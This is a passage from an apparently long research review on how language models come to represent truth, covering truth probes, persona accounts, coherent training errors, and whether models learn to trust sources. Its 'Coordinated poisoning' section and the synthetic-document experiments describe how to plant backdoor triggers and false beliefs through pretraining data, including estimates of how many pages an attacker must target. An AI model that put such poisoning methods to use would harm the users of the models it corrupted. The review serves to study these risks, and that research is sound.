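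In the artificial data, "true" means only that an attribute appears with a subject more often than any other attribute does. This definition works well because the errors are random. Even if only one example in ten were true, the errors would be spread over 511 alternatives, so the correct attribute would still appear more than 50 times as often as any particular wrong one.

Real errors are less evenly spread because many people repeat the same misconception. If a misconception appears more often than its correction, this mechanism would store the misconception and treat the correction as a sign of unreliable text. Errors that follow a consistent rule are a further difficulty. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compares them with random errors.

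The data also has only one kind of relation, so no fact follows from another, whereas someone born in Paris must have been born in France. The two statements in an example are always reliable or unreliable together, while the clustering in MAVEN-FACT was slight. A single bit also cannot distinguish a mistake from a lie or a novel, since all three can differ from what the model has stored. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise, and probably not the only one.

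### Signs of the mechanism in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text. They showed it claims about which language a person speaks, then had it complete another. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower than after true ones. They took the average activations for true statements, subtracted the average for false statements, and added three times the difference to the model's activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

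The steering result shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but neither result shows how Llama came to behave this way. A model might give a wrong language after two wrong languages because it continues whatever pattern is in the prompt, and it could have learned to do this from text that has nothing to do with truth.

Saved copies of a model from different points in training give better evidence of the order of events. Ravfogel and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B, another open model, using four-sentence prompts in which the earlier sentences were all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed facts correctly and how well a probe could tell the true contexts from the false ones. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true context above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

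After 1,000 steps, Pythia completed under 1 per cent of the facts and the probe did no better than guessing. By step 20,000 the model completed 66 per cent and the probe scored 0.75, and by the end of training they had reached 88 per cent and 0.83. The two abilities grew together, without the sharp break seen in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the truth signal builds up gradually over many layers. Pythia may therefore not share the small network's detailed mechanism, even if training gives both the same incentive to separate true statements from false ones.

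Newer models show the same gradual improvement. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that, during the first stage of pretraining, a truth probe's error fell from 0.286 to 0.151 in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 and from 0.177 to 0.103 in the 32-billion version.

Two results from small models fit the idea that a model detects false statements by comparing them with stored facts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", and read the activations at the full stop, which is the same token in both sentences. The truth signal was absent before the first layer, so the network must have computed it, and at the layer where the signal was clearest, attention contributed more to it than the feed-forward parts did. The signal was also less reliable where the model had stored fewer of the facts, as this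 idea predicts. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a single direction scored 0.94 on common facts but 0.79 on facts from CounterFact, only about a third of which the model could complete.

### Learning who tells the truth

An earlier explanation is that a model learns to group the people and organisations that write its training text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, call each source an agent and a group of similar agents a persona. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, write in a similar formal style and agree on many facts. No source covers every subject, but a model that groups such sources can connect accuracy about vaccines with accuracy about history. It can then infer from the style of a passage whether the writer belongs to the truthful group, and use that to predict what comes next.

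Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, with questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. A probe given only the activations for the question could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65 per cent. This is better than guessing, but the probe still made many errors. They note that it may be responding to the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

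Finetuning had a larger effect. Training Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39 to 74 per cent, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 per cent. The training answers contained no facts that would help with the test questions, so the model must have learned something more general. Part of what it learned may be a habit specific to the benchmark, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, human judges found a rise only from 54 to 59 per cent after truthful training, which is within the margin of error, but untruthful training lowered the figure to 31 per cent.

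Their most controlled evidence comes from small transformers trained on invented arithmetic. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and every equation began with the name of the agent that wrote it. In one version of the data, some agents were nearly always truthful and others nearly always untruthful. For an operator it had never seen a given agent use, the model predicted that a truthful agent would use the true meaning and an untruthful agent the false one. In another version, the agents seen with every operator were each truthful about only some operators, so none of them was truthful throughout. The model then predicted that even the most truthful of the other agents would use the false meaning of the operator it had not been seen using, because the agent it most resembled used that meaning.

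Joshi and colleagues could also read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations before it answered, whichever kind of agent the equation named. The model seems to compute both answers and output the one that fits the agent. If larger models do the same, finetuning for truthfulness may only need to change which answer a model outputs, which would explain why a small number of examples has such a broad effect.

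### Telling the two explanations apart

Ravfogel and colleagues see their hypothesis as a simple way to make the persona account measurable. The two are compatible but differ in the evidence a model uses. In the persona account, the model recognises the kind of speaker, often by style. The artificial data of Ravfogel and colleagues has no stylistic cues, so the model can judge a passage only by comparing its claims with stored facts. Their experiments show that a truth direction can form without such cues, while the arithmetic experiments show that a model can use a speaker's identity when the text provides it. It remains unclear how much each kind of evidence contributes in models trained on ordinary text.

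For short factual statements, style cannot be the whole explanation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers to predict truth from wording alone, and on most standard truth datasets they did little better than guessing. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish translations, they had an accuracy of 0.50, while probes on a language model's activations had reached 0.96 and 0.99. A probe that succeeds on such statements must use something the model has learned about their content.

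Role-play experiments show that a model's internal representation of truth also depends on who is speaking. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that when a model takes on a persona with a historically different worldview, this representation shifts part of the way towards the persona's beliefs. We would not expect any shift if the model simply compared statements with stored facts, and the shift should be larger if it had fully adopted the persona's worldview.

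*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a more selective effect in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. After a conversation about chakras, the model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general factual questions was still 95 per cent. On the chakra questions, factual and non-factual answers also swapped sides along a direction that had separated them. If the model had used a single reliability bit for the whole conversation, both scores should have fallen. It seems to have represented what it should say about a particular subject in that conversation.

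Probes are a risky way to settle this question. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, and many failed to flag the falsehoods. Many also responded strongly to features that accompany truth in their training data, such as whether an answer follows instructions or how likely the model was to give it. When a probe's output matches a character's beliefs, that may therefore be due more to how researchers trained the probe than to how the model represents truth.

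A direct test would vary style and content separately. Researchers could write true and false claims in the style of an encyclopedia and of a conspiracy forum, and measure how each combination changes a model's answer to an unrelated factual question. If the model mainly infers personas from style, false claims in encyclopedic prose should barely reduce its accuracy. If it mainly compares claims with stored facts, they should reduce its accuracy nearly as much as false claims in the forum's style. Claims about obscure people would further distinguish these explanations, because the model has no stored facts about such people and only style could affect its next answer.

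## When does training favour the truth, and when any consistent story?

In the artificial data that Ravfogel and colleagues used to explain the truth bit, every false statement was a random error. But many real falsehoods, such as those in a conspiracy theory or an outdated textbook, are repeated consistently and fit together. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested whether this consistency matters. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. A model that favoured one solution over the other therefore had to be responding to the structure of the errors.

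### Random errors and coherent errors

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, solved step by step. A typical problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the version with random errors, the program changes a step arbitrarily, so the wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In the version with coherent errors, it applies the same false rule to every problem of a type, so the answers are wrong but predictable. For brackets the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and gives the answer 2x + 5.

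Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters on this corpus, and models with up to 3.08 billion parameters on larger sets of similar problems. Even the largest is far smaller than today's leading models.

### Counting all the wrong answers

Researchers usually measure a model's preference for the truth by comparing the probability it gives the correct answer with the probability it gives one wrong answer. This exaggerates the preference whenever an error can take several forms.

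Suppose the wrong solution to each problem ends in one of four wrong answers, chosen at random. A model that has learned only that half of all solutions are correct gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. It can't predict which wrong answer will appear, so it divides the other 0.5 equally and gives each one 0.125. When the correct answer is compared with any one wrong answer, it has 80 per cent of their combined probability. This is true for every problem, even though the four wrong answers together are as probable as the correct one.

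Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of every wrong answer the program could have written:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(false_N)].

In the example this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50 per cent. A model that memorised which error went with each problem would also score 50 per cent, since it would give the correct answer and that error a probability of 0.5 each. Only a score above 50 per cent is evidence that a model favours correct answers more than their frequency alone would explain.

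The two measures give very different pictures of the same models:

| Parameters | Random errors, against one error | Random errors, against all errors | Coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

A model with 86 million parameters gives the correct answer 59.0 per cent of the probability, a real but modest advantage. The comparison with a single error makes this advantage look three times as large. Smaller models show no preference for correct answers on the full measure.

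Small models also give probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their very low scores don't mean that they prefer errors. When Krestnikov trained models on related problems with no errors at all, the correct answer's share was 99.7 per cent at 86 million parameters but only 64.1 per cent at 3.5 million. A drop this large could hide a weak preference for the truth. The model size at which the preference appears depends on the data. On a second corpus, where each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution, the share was already 57.6 per cent at 12 million parameters, compared with 59.4 per cent at 86 million.

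The preference for correct answers also persists when errors outnumber correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution in the training data, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 36.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected if they had only matched the frequencies in the data.

When the errors followed one of the main coherent rules, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. Their scores were slightly under 50 per cent because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, they stayed within a point of 50, while the scores against random errors were between 54.5 and 56.8 per cent.

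One consistent false rule did lose to the truth, so consistency alone does not always protect a false rule from correction. The rule adds a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and leaves the other steps correct. The correct answer's share was 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6 per cent at 86 million. Krestnikov did not test why this rule lost. It may be harder to learn because it treats the first multiplication differently from any others.

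### Errors a model can predict

Another experiment kept the same list of possible errors and changed only how the program chose among them. Each arithmetic problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. In one corpus, the program picked one at random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined how far the wrong answer was from the correct one, a pattern that a model could learn.

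At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9 per cent when the choices were random and 43.4 per cent when they followed the learnable pattern. The contrast was similar in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which made the pattern harder to learn, the share was close to 49 per cent.

The correct answer still had 65.1 per cent of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the pattern selected. Its share fell below half when the other wrong answers were counted too, so the result doesn't show that the models came to prefer the false answers. They could have been less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov can't tell which happened, because he kept only the ratios and deleted these models' weights. The experiment suggests that how predictable an error is matters more than the fact that it is false.

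### The compression idea

Half the solutions in the main corpus are wrong, so a model minimises its log loss by giving correct answers exactly 50 per cent of the probability. A model that gives them 59 per cent predicts the corpus slightly worse than it could. The log loss alone therefore does not explain the preference for correct answers, which must come from what is easier for networks to learn.

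Krestnikov began with the idea that they find short descriptions easier. According to the principle of minimum description length, the best account of some data minimises

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of the account and L(D | M) is the length of whatever must still be written down to recover the data from it. The log loss, measured in bits, is the length of text that a model leaves to be written down, so a lower loss makes the second term shorter.

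If each of 5,000 wrong solutions takes one of four equally likely forms, recording the forms requires 2 bits per solution, or 10,000 bits in total. The false rule a(b + c) = ab + c fits on one short line, however many problems it covers. A learner that favours short descriptions should therefore favour correct rules over random errors, but not over equally short false rules.

The main results fit this account, but two experiments designed to test it more closely do not support it. In the first, the program had several false rules and chose one at random for each problem. With two rules, describing each wrong solution takes one more bit, to specify which rule applies, and this extra length should favour the correct answers. In models of 3.5 million parameters, the correct answer won 47 per cent of comparisons with a single error when there was one false rule, and 79 per cent when there were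 two. The first version of the paper used this jump as its main evidence for compression. But the correct answer's share against all errors combined hardly moved, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent, because the second rule had only divided the wrong answers' probability between two forms.

The second experiment made a single false rule longer by giving it a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent as the table grew, but its share against all the errors the table could produce fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many entries, so each individual error looks weak.

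Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that models favour the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. The learnable pattern of errors is still consistent with an explanation based on compression, because a model that can predict the next error needs no extra bits to record it. But a pattern with a shorter description is also easier to predict, and the experiment can't separate these two properties, so compression remains the motivation for the work rather than one of its findings.

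### A consistently altered Wikipedia

Krestnikov also tested models on real prose from 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In one corpus he replaced names consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. He trained models on equal amounts of original and altered text, then compared the probabilities they gave to the two versions of each new paragraph. The original was more probable in only 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of pairs, so the models had no tendency to favour the real names.

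When he replaced names at random, models preferred the original in about 70 per cent of pairs, but this number can't be interpreted. Each paragraph had so many possible false versions that a model matching frequencies would prefer the original in nearly every pair. The result for consistent replacement is sound because each paragraph had only one false version. But those models were trained on nothing else, whereas training on the whole web would include plenty of other text about France.

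### Misconceptions that many people repeat

When a coherent false system is more common than the true one, frequency largely decides which one the model favours. Krestnikov found that, in models with 3.5 million parameters, a coherent false rule beat the true one in 72 per cent of comparisons when it made up 60 per cent of the corpus, and in 90 per cent when it made up 80 per cent. The comparison is fair because each problem had only one false answer.

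Popular misconceptions are often consistent and common. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA, the benchmark that Joshi and colleagues used, to measure how often models repeat them. It has 817 questions (*TriEval*, 2026). *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) calls the errors that TruthfulQA targets imitative falsehoods. These are myths that models repeat because they are in the training data, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Krestnikov regards his coherent errors as a controlled version of the same problem.

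TruthfulQA is still used. *CHORD* (2026), which develops a method for detecting false answers, uses its lists of accepted and misleading answers. But a high score today is weaker evidence of truthfulness than it was in 2021. As *Social Reasoning in Machines* points out, tests like this rely on models not having seen the questions, which have now been public for years. Wording can also give answers away, and *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove this problem from truthfulness benchmarks. Lin, Evans and James Chua released a revised version of TruthfulQA with two answer choices in January 2025.

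Models don't steadily get better at favouring truth over plausibility as they train. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models examples that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true.

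### Repetition against existing knowledge

Frequency matters for ordinary facts too. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, from early in training, how often a fact appears strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. But *LMEnt* (2025) found that models forgot some facts that appeared more than a thousand times in a stretch of training, and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer.

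A few repetitions of a falsehood are not enough to displace a fact that a model has already learned. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false versions of 52 well-known facts. When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. When half were false, they did so only 27 to 33 per cent of the time, probably because they had learned the facts beforehand. When 90 per cent or more were false, the figure was above 55 per cent. Individual answers tended to flip suddenly after long stable periods, but did not become much less decisive overall.

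The two versions of a fact seem to compete in the network's late layers. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on conflicting biographies of invented people, such as two that named different universities for the same person. In a GPT-2 XL model trained this way, uncertainty fell until about layer 40 of 48, just as it did in a model trained without conflicts, but then it rose again. Churina and colleagues also found that the shift towards false answers was concentrated in the late layers.

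Repeating a false statement in training can change a model's direct answer without changing much else. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on false statements about capital cities, with 1,000 statements per country. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. They were then tested with a game in which a fixed program has to find a country's capital among eight cards. The program asks the model seven yes/no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on the true capitals. In most of these games, the models did not act as if they believed the false claim.

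Models apply a claim more widely when the documents they are trained on are more varied. Slocum and colleagues generated sets of 40,000 synthetic documents, varying the number of different prompts they used. Greater variety made little difference to answers to direct questions, but the false claim carried over much better to related tasks. The documents also had to agree with one another. When the researchers revised a set of poor documents one feature at a time, belief increased substantially when they made the documents more consistent with the false story and more direct about it. Making them more realistic mattered much less.

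A model can also learn a false story without consistently repeating its details. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires mentioned arson arrests, but only seven of those gave the number 183. In a further test, training on passages with the correct number but the wording "arrests for arson" still produced the false story, while training on passages with the wrong number and accurate wording did not. Checking the answers only for the number would therefore miss much of what the model had learned.

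### What a model learns later

The order of training also matters, but later text does not simply replace earlier text. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models one fact and then ten others. Models could still answer questions about the first fact 44 to 48 per cent of the time if the later facts came as varied examples, but only 8 or 9 per cent of the time if they came as repeated statements. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's activations encode how recently it trained on something, and that this trace survived 30 further passes through old and new data mixed together. A model might in principle use such a trace to prefer the newer of two conflicting claims, although the newer claim may be the false one.

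Further training on unrelated text is a poor way to correct a falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training a model on text that left out the affected countries, the number of false capitals in its 165 answers rose from 121 to 146. Training on true statements did restore the correct answers to direct questions. But where false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the corrected models found the right capital in only 10.8 per cent of games, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4 per cent after the same correction. The damage was much smaller where the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, which is closer to how people encounter falsehoods on the web.

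### Coordinated poisoning

Anyone who can publish many consistent pages could try to exploit these effects. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* calls this "LLM grooming" and describes a suspected case, the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. Two organisations that track disinformation confirmed that some major chatbots had cited the network to support false claims. But a chatbot can cite a page it has just found in a web search, so these citations don't show that training on the pages changed any model's beliefs.

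Planted text can plausibly reach a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments under other people's web pages. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that still carried them passed the quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13 per cent chance of success. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final corpus would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated software could do.

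The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This does not mean that 250 documents could change what a model believes about the capital of France, because ordinary text contains many statements about Paris but nothing that competes with a made-up trigger phrase. Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to implant a false claim, and more for the least plausible claims.

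Graf and colleagues planted opinions in training data, such as the claim that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. When these made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the promoted company in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a model trained on clean data. Instruction tuning both models on clean data shrank the gap from 19 points to 2.6. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the gap shrank from 18.6 points to 7.4. Later training on clean conversations may therefore weaken planted preferences more in larger models, but 1.3 billion parameters is still small. A preference between two car makers is also easier to undo than a false account of an event repeated consistently across thousands of training documents.

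## Can a model learn which sources to trust without being told?

If repetition can lead a model to favor a falsehood, the model needs some way to give one page more weight than another. People often do this by asking where a claim came from. Training text often comes with its source's name, such as a web address, but an address like en.wikipedia.org doesn't mark the text after it as accurate. Scientist AI would mark the difference by using separate forms for verified and merely reported statements. Without such marks, a model can learn how reliable a source is only by comparing that source's text with text from elsewhere.

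The log loss rewards a model for learning which sources help it predict other text, and these are not always the truthful ones. A shop's receipts may be perfectly accurate, but they help predict almost nothing else on the web. If 70 out of 100 pages on a subject repeat a popular myth and the other 30 correct it, a page that states the myth helps predict more of the others than a page that corrects it.

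### Random tags with a track record

The main experiment on this question dates from 2023 and used models that are old and small by today's standards. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model that has seen one source prove useful will learn more from that source later. The paper calls this effect implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary training, without being designed to, changes how much the model learns from later text depending on cues in that text.

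The researchers took 4,000 famous people from a database and wrote six questions about each, covering facts such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. They replaced most of the names with random strings, so a training example might ask what "xyz" did and give the answer "Queen". Separate examples, called definitions, linked each string to a person, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Every definition began with a tag of six random characters that stood for a source. The tags meant nothing to the model beforehand, so any difference in how it treated them had to come from the experiment.

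In the first stage, researchers finetuned the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on definitions, questions and answers. The definitions for 1,000 people had a reliable tag and named the person the answers described. The definitions for another 1,000 had an unreliable tag and always named the wrong person. For example, a definition might link "abc" to Socrates, while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom. Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting information across examples.

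The second stage had only definitions, with new strings and new people. Some definitions had the reliable tag and others had the unreliable one, but all of them were correct. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict both sets of definitions about equally well. Yet it answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, each with new strings and a new division of the people. It was larger when the researchers asked the model directly which name a string stood for.

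### When reputation outweighs the evidence

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also made the tags less dependable. When each tag was right for half of its people, the model ignored the tags and learned more from whichever definitions matched the answers. The better the tags predicted which definitions were correct, the more the model favoured the reliable tag. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable one wrong 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed the reliable tag's few wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's few correct ones, even though its training data included answers that contradicted those wrong definitions. A model could therefore pick up occasional errors from a source with a good record.

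Among the Pythia models, the effect was first noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. This may be partly because the task requires knowledge that small models lack, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and, more weakly, in a tiny network trained from scratch on number puzzles. In the direct test, the model showed the effect only if the definition ended with the person's name. This fits other evidence that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

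The two-stage experiment is better evidence that the model learned to discount a bad source than that it learned to favour a good one. The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. If the model had learned to favour the reliable tag and discount the unreliable one, the new tag should have come between them. Instead, it beat even the reliable tag on the direct question about names. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, although the reliable tag came out ahead when they trained on all the data in a single stage.

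### How ordinary training could produce the effect

One explanation concerns the direction in which each training example pushes the weights. Training on a definition D moves the weights a small step, of size η, against the gradient of the loss on D, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. For simple gradient descent, this step changes the loss on a question Q about the same person by approximately

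ΔL(Q) ≈ −η ∇L(D) · ∇L(Q).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn to predict the definition without getting better at answering the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients for the new people before the second stage began, and found that the definition and question gradients were more closely aligned for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one.

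This describes how one tag can have more influence than another, but not why the first stage aligned the gradients. Training in small batches is known to favour weights at which the gradients of different examples agree. The effect weakened as batches grew and almost disappeared when each step used all the data. But large batches also made the model worse at the task in general, so this test can't show that batch size affected trust in particular.

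The other explanation is that the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, and learns in the first stage to retrieve only those with the reliable tag. To test this, the researchers trained a probe on the model's activations as it processed a question, to identify which tag the definition had carried. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than guessing. The model therefore probably does not retrieve a fact along with its source and then discard it because the source is bad. The tag seems to have left no record of the source that the model could use later.

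### Later work on source tags

Researchers have since extended this experiment more than they have repeated it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats the result as inference to a hidden cause, where the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain why other data agree with it. It also credits Berglund and colleagues with finding a similar preference for reliable sources in 2023. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a related risk in finetuning on annotated questions. Reliable annotations can come to control the model's answers, even though every training answer is correct.

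The largest test leaves open whether a model can learn to trust some sources more than others when they really do differ in usefulness. Slocum and colleagues, partly to look for implicit meta-learning, credited a false claim to famous, invented or unnamed sources and found that the source made no difference to belief. All their finetuning documents supported the same story, so no source had a better record than another. A difference could have appeared only if the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had already learned in pretraining to absorb more from prestigious names. The result is good evidence that Llama has no strong habit of that kind.

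*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, gives a reason why pretraining might be a poor way to teach models which sources to trust. Models often train on one document at a time, and seldom on several about the same subject together. A person can compare two newspapers and notice that one is repeatedly wrong, but a model has to build up that comparison in its weights, from documents that may be billions of words apart in the training data.

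### Junk data and a token that marks what to remember

A source tag can also help a model prioritize useful information when storing facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a randomly chosen birthday, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Because they generated the facts themselves, they could calculate how many bits of knowledge a model stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 for models trained on each fact 100 times.

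They then mixed in junk. One-eighth of the training text came from the useful biographies, and each of those facts still appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that the same person would almost never appear twice. The model stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge. Showing each useful fact three times as often reduced the drop to a factor of 3, but also tripled the amount of training.

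Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography worked better. With 100 exposures, the loss in stored knowledge shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 exposures, the model stored as much as a model trained without junk did after 100. Nobody told the model what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and conclude that a model can learn on its own which websites are rich in knowledge and prioritize them.

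"Junk" here means text whose facts did not come up again, not text that was false. The same program generated both sets of biographies in the same style, and the junk was no less accurate than the rest. But memorising facts that never recurred would hardly ever help the model predict later text. When the junk instead described just 1,000 people over and over, it did not harm the storage of useful facts. The token therefore marked text that was useful to memorise, so a model could give a website full of often-repeated myths the same priority as an encyclopedia.

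### Web addresses in pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried a similar idea on real web text. For the first 90 per cent of training, they put the website's name before each document and calculated the loss only on the document. For the last 10 per cent, the cooldown, they left out the names so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 per cent after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Skipping the cooldown lowered the first model's average to 50.3 per cent.

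An address can help because a model otherwise has to guess what kind of document it is reading. *Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses this as a sum over possible sources s:

P(next token | text so far) = Σₛ P(next token | text so far, s) × P(s | text so far).

Suppose the next word has a probability of 0.9 if the text is from an encyclopedia and 0.3 if it is from a joke forum. A model that assigns equal probability to the two sources should give the word a probability of 0.6, for a loss of about 0.51 if the word does come next. If the address shows that the text is from the encyclopedia, the model can use 0.9, and the loss falls to about 0.11. The model can make this gain without learning which source is more accurate.

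Gao and colleagues found that replacing each address with a random string left the model's average score unchanged at 56.7 per cent. Short topic descriptions written by another language model worked almost as well. The benefit seems to come from grouping related documents. They suggest that the model may then prioritise the more useful groups, or may simply organise the data better without ranking the groups. Only the first would amount to learning which sources to trust.

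The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain from the cooldown method using different data and tests. They did find a benefit when they mixed text with and without full URLs throughout training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when each test question came after five worked examples. Without the examples, the two kinds of model did about equally well when both were trained on 100 billion tokens.

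The formula suggests this happens because a model that usually has the address gets less practice at working out the source from the text, and a short prompt contains few clues. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied this with artificial languages, in which a full label cut the number of possible grammars by a factor of 32. Training with labels helped when a later prompt was long enough to reveal the grammar, but could make the model worse when the prompt was short.

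Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi saw no benefit from labelling documents by quality. A follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), *Beyond URLs*, traced this to the scale, which had only three levels. When they used the same classifier's scores to one decimal place, quality labels saved about as much training as addresses did. Using both together added nothing by the end of training. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks after 100 billion tokens, with five worked examples:

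| Placed before each training document | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Fine-grained quality score | 47.3 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 |
| Five blank tokens | 47.1 |

A 40 per cent saving in training text therefore corresponds to a final lead of about one point. Part of the fall in training loss is also unrelated to reputation, because the end of a web address often summarises the page and contains some of its words. The quality score is a classifier's estimate of how educational a page is, and the classifier was trained on another model's ratings. A clear, well-organised lesson with a factual error could score highly.

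The blank tokens are the most interesting result for a model that isn't told about its sources. Every document had the same five tokens, so they carried no information, yet they recovered part of the benefit. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens reflected the document's quality, so it seems to have used the extra space to sort documents by quality on its own.

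Developers have begun to use source labels on a larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 11 billion active parameters. Its developers began each training example with labels for its content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict these labels as well as the text. After that, the labels stayed in the input but no longer counted towards the loss.

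### Useful sources and truthful ones

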